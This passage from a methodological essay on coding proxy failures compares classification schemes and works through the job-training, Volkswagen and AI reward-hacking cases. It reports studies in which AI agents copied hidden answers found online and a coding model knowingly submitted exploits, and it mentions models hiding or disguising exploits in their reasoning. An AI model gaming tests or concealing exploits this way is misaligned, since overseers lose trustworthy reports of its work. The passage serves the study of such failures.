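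*Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11* distinguishes three terms used with ICD-11, WHO's current disease classification. "Due to" implies a clear causal link, "possibly secondary to" leaves the link unclear, and "accompanied by" implies none. Histories of proxy failures often blur these distinctions, because a story told in chronological order sounds like a chain of causes.

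### Chains of software weaknesses

The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware, run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* covers failures that involve more than one weakness. In a chain, one weakness directly creates the conditions that another needs. For example, a program may calculate how much memory it needs and get a number too large to store, so it sets aside too little memory and then writes past the end of it. MITRE calls the first weakness "primary" and the second "resultant".

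In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time, and MITRE's *Composites* adds that removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The job-training centres' use of closing dates was a composite. It required both a measure that counted jobs only on the day a case closed and a rule that let centres choose that day, so changing either would have ended it. The Medicare Advantage overpayment is neither a chain nor a composite, because selection and coding each add billions of dollars on their own.

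Slippage rarely creates the conditions for manipulation as directly as MITRE's definition of a chain requires. Often the two share a cause. The depot had only forty ratings, so a lucky average was likely and a few relatives could change it. The luck came first, but the small sample explains both problems. A programmer can test whether one weakness led to another by fixing the first and running the program again, but nobody can do that with the depot.

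MITRE also used to publish a list of weaknesses that can be links in a chain, but withdrew it because, according to its *Chain Elements*, any weakness can be one. If nearly every proxy is inexact, the label "began with slippage" has the same defect, since it fits nearly every case.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of chains to AI agents. They examined 456 recorded runs from three sets of test tasks and found reward hacking in 314 of them. They divided these runs into 419 episodes, counting repeated attempts by one route as a single episode and independent routes separately. For each episode, they recorded the main weakness that the agent used, any further weaknesses in causal order, and the first visible condition that made the exploit possible.

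In one run, an agent found the hidden answers online and built its submission from them. First, the agent had access to information that should have been out of reach. Then the test could not distinguish a copied answer from one the agent had worked out. Zheng and colleagues also recorded timing, and the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run. They deliberately did not infer motives, so their records cover the form of a failure and the order of events but not what the agent knew.

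### Origin and use in biology

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists used "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for its present role and for any feature that is useful now, however it arose. They kept the word for the first meaning and coined "exaptation" for a feature that arose in some other way and later acquired its present use.

The depot's two labels describe a mismatch between origin and current use, which the single word "exaptation" also describes. If an engineer fitted a temperature switch to protect a cold engine, and the company later kept it only because it helped the car pass an emissions test, the switch would be an exaptation. Audi's test-recognising software would not be, because Volkswagen borrowed it to do the same job.

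Some biologists think the word "exaptation" is useless. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, a 2015 post on a biology blog, argues that the change from flying to swimming in penguins' wings does not need a new term, and that this one confuses more than it clarifies. If most adaptations began as something else, "exaptation" is as uninformative as MITRE's withdrawn list. "Adaptation" and "exaptation" also leave out everything between a trait's origin and the present, and neither term is about knowledge, because evolution doesn't involve any.

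### Intent as a separate field

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded their causes in three separate fields: whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each field also has an "Other" option. Using separate fields avoids the main problem with "adversarial", which mixes who acted with what they wanted. Of the risks they could code, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and 30% were "Other".

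Each risk gets only one value per field, which suits a risk described in a report but not an event whose intent changes. The coding model first mistook its exploit for a correct solution and later submitted it knowing it was wrong, so its case would need two values for intent. The timing field would not separate the two stages either, because both came before deployment.

### A record by period

These schemes suggest a record with one row for each period of a failure. A new row starts when the form, the people acting, their knowledge or the measure itself changes. Two mechanisms that operate at the same time get a row each. Besides the evidence, each row includes a link to what came before:

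- **Caused:** the earlier failure gave someone a reason to act that they would not otherwise have had.
- **Enabled:** it gave them the means.
- **Preceded:** it came first but had no known effect.

"Unknown" is a legitimate entry in any column. For the job-training programme, the record looks like this.

| Period | Form | Who acted | What they knew | Evidence | Link to earlier period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
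| Before the 1982 act, with no money at stake | Causal | Centres | Probably aware | Cases stayed open for two or three years | None known |
| 1980s, jobs counted on closing day | Causal, plus slippage of unknown size | Centres | Aware | Closing dates varied with distance from the target | Enabled |
| 1990s, jobs counted after three months | Causal, mixed with real help | Case managers | Knew the cut-off, motives unclear | Survey in 1994 | Enabled, through the redesign |
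| From 2000, earnings compared before and after | Regressional | Nobody | Not applicable | Earnings tend to dip before training | Unknown |
| From 2000, choice of trainees | Probably regressional | Centres | Probably aware | Auditors' findings in 2002 | Unknown |

The first row is a forerunner and not strictly a proxy failure, because nobody was yet rewarding the centres. It is included because it shows that they already had the means to cause one. The last two rows cover the same years but different mechanisms. Nobody creates the dip in earnings, but centres exploit the measure's error when they admit the people most likely to do well, as the recruitment agency did.

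Volkswagen's record is shorter.

| Period | Form | Who acted | What they knew | Evidence | Link to earlier period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2004–08, Audi's European diesels | Causal | Audi's engineers | Almost certainly aware | Two states' allegations, which anonymous company sources contradict | None known |
| From the 2009 models, American diesels | Causal | Volkswagen's engineers and supervisors | Aware | Emails and meetings from 2006, later road tests | Enabled |
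| 2014–15, false explanations to regulators | Unchanged | Managers and employees | Aware | Volkswagen's guilty plea | Caused |

If Audi never sold cars with the software, the first row describes only a forerunner. "Enabled" is still right for the second row, because Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea. "Caused" is right for the third, because without the software there would have been nothing to hide. The record leaves out any accuracy the emissions test lost without cheating before these cars, since nobody seems to have measured it.

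The AI run is the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained on flawed tests. The boundaries between its periods are approximate.

| Period | Form | Who acted | What it knew | Evidence | Link to earlier period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 100 | Mostly honest solutions, with some causal exploits | Model | Usually defended exploits as correct at step 40 | Complete tests and the model's reasoning | None |
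| Steps 100 to 164 | Probably regressional, as partly correct solutions spread | Model | Mixed | The same | Unknown |
| From step 164 | Causal | Model | Usually recognised exploits as wrong by step 200 | The same, plus tests on its internal activity | Enabled by its understanding; role of partly correct solutions unknown |

The final entry rests on two findings. First, Beigi and colleagues found that the model's understanding of exploits predicted its later behaviour. Copies that hacked less than 5% of the time but understood exploits well reached a hack rate of 37% within 20 steps, while copies that already hacked 15–30% of the time but understood little reached only 25%. Second, suppressing the internal patterns linked to this understanding reduced hacking more than suppressing random or unrelated patterns did. The understanding therefore contributed to the hacking as well as preceding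 it. It was not enough to cause hacking on its own, though, because the model kept it while training on the complete tests and almost stopped hacking.

None of this shows that the partly correct solutions led to the exploits. To find out, someone would have to train a similar model without the middle period and see whether it hacked any later.

### What extra labels cost

A record like this can describe far more histories than anyone could usefully count. With three forms, three possible producers (nobody, the regulator or an agent) and three states of knowledge (unaware, aware or unknown), a single period has up to 27 descriptions. Two periods joined by one of four links, including "unknown", give

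27 × 27 × 4 = 2,916 histories,

compared with 4 × 4 = 16 if each period had one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four labels. Many of the combinations would never occur, but among 100 cases few would match exactly.

Totals also become harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues' data contain 419 episodes of reward hacking in 314 runs, so counting episodes gives a total a third higher than counting runs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sorted hacks in coding sessions into 54 types and found that about 39% of their examples had more than one. Percentages by type therefore add up to more than 100%. When *RH-Detect* (2026) combined data from eleven public collections, it had to merge those 54 types into a smaller common scheme.

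Death statistics use a fixed rule to count each death under one cause, while the death certificate keeps the others. A database of proxy failures could similarly count each case once, under its main mechanism when the case reaches a fixed age, and also store the full record.

### How well coders agree

Two people who read the same case may fill in the record differently, and some of their agreement will be luck. Suppose two coders each read 20 cases and label half of them adversarial. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 10. In fact they agree on 14. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

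kappa = (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders agreed on 70% of cases, but achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. If each coder calls 18 of the 20 cases adversarial, chance alone would produce

20 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 16.4 agreements.

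Coders who agreed on 18 cases would then get a kappa of only (18 − 16.4) / (20 − 16.4) = 0.44. A collection of famous scandals would probably have this problem, because most of its cases would involve manipulation. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) deals with it by reporting a second statistic that is less sensitive to how common each label is.

Nobody seems to have published agreement figures for the four Goodhart kinds. Most of the figures for reward hacking measure agreement on whether a hack occurred. The two AI judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On one task, where the data were pure noise and real success was impossible, kappa fell to 0.52 because the judges differed on how good a score had to be to count as more than luck. That question is close to the line between slippage and exploitation. The judges' definition of reward hacking covered both deliberate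 exploitation and ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on a flawed proxy, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that they could tell the two apart.

It seems harder to code what kind of failure occurred than whether one occurred. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. They matched the final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm resulted, but only 60–72% of the time on how the agent had failed. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared three AI models as coders and found that they agreed less on more detailed labels. All three gave the same detailed label to 330 of 523 passages (63%).

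Deshpande and colleagues are an exception, with a kappa of 0.78 for whether a hack was present and 0.82 for its type. But an AI model wrote their examples to fit the 54 types, which probably made the types easier to recognise than in real cases.

There is less evidence about coding what an agent knew. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to label whether a model's written reasoning admitted an exploit, hid it or disguised it as legitimate, and checked the labels against human judgement. Such labels may still not show what the model knew, because a model that hides an exploit may write the same thing as one that has not noticed it. Slattery and colleagues' scheme has a separate field for intent, but they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree on it.

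Small disagreements add up across a record. If two coders agreed 80% of the time on each of five columns, and their disagreements were independent, they would fill in a whole row identically only

0.8⁵ = 33%

of the time. *Benchmark Contamination* includes a sensible precaution, which is to publish the results under each coder's labels as well as the agreed ones. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on who did the coding.

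### When to add a label

One way to limit the number of labels is to add one only if it has its own evidence and changes what someone should do. Zheng and colleagues similarly put two failures in the same class only if both cross the same boundary and need the same evidence and the same repair. This makes the classes useful to developers. For four of the seven classes, running the tests in a separate environment would have removed the exploit route in 82–95% of the exposed tasks, but it would not have helped with the class in which the test itself accepts the wrong thing.

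Applied to the three records, the rule removes some labels and keeps others:

- **Volkswagen's 2013 update**, which used steering wheel movement to detect tests more accurately, gets no label of its own. The evidence for it is good, but the remedy is the same as for the original software.
- **Volkswagen's false explanations** do get one, because a regulator who knows about them should rely on its own road tests and not on the company's account.
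- **Slippage in the job-training programme during the 1980s** fails on evidence. The measure was certainly imperfect, but nobody can separate the harm from that and the harm from gaming.
- **The two mechanisms from 2000** both pass. Averaging earnings over a longer period before training would reduce the first, but it would not stop centres from choosing the easiest trainees.

It is less clear whether the AI run needs a second label. The model used the same exploit before and after it understood that the exploit was wrong, and better tests would penalise it in both periods. The difference may still matter later, because the model relapsed quickly when the flawed tests returned. A developer who knew this might correct the tests and also go back to a copy from before the model understood that the exploit was wrong. But Beigi and colleagues did not test whether an earlier copy would relapse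 more slowly, so the case for a second label is still weak.

What someone should do also depends on their role. For example, a prosecutor needs a label for intent, which would add nothing to a Medicare audit.

A rule based on repairs leaves some failures without a class. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 43% of the conditions that enabled an exploit fitted none of its classes. About half of the notes on these conditions described attempts that relied on a weakness the test did not have. Another fifth shared a pattern that the researchers proposed as a new class, so the notes were worth keeping even without a label.

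The evidence requirement is more of a problem for researchers studying the staged sequence. Early slippage is usually the worst-documented part of a failure, so the requirement would remove it more often than later manipulation, and failures would seem to begin with cheating more often than they do. These researchers should keep a row for the early period even if every entry in it is "unknown".
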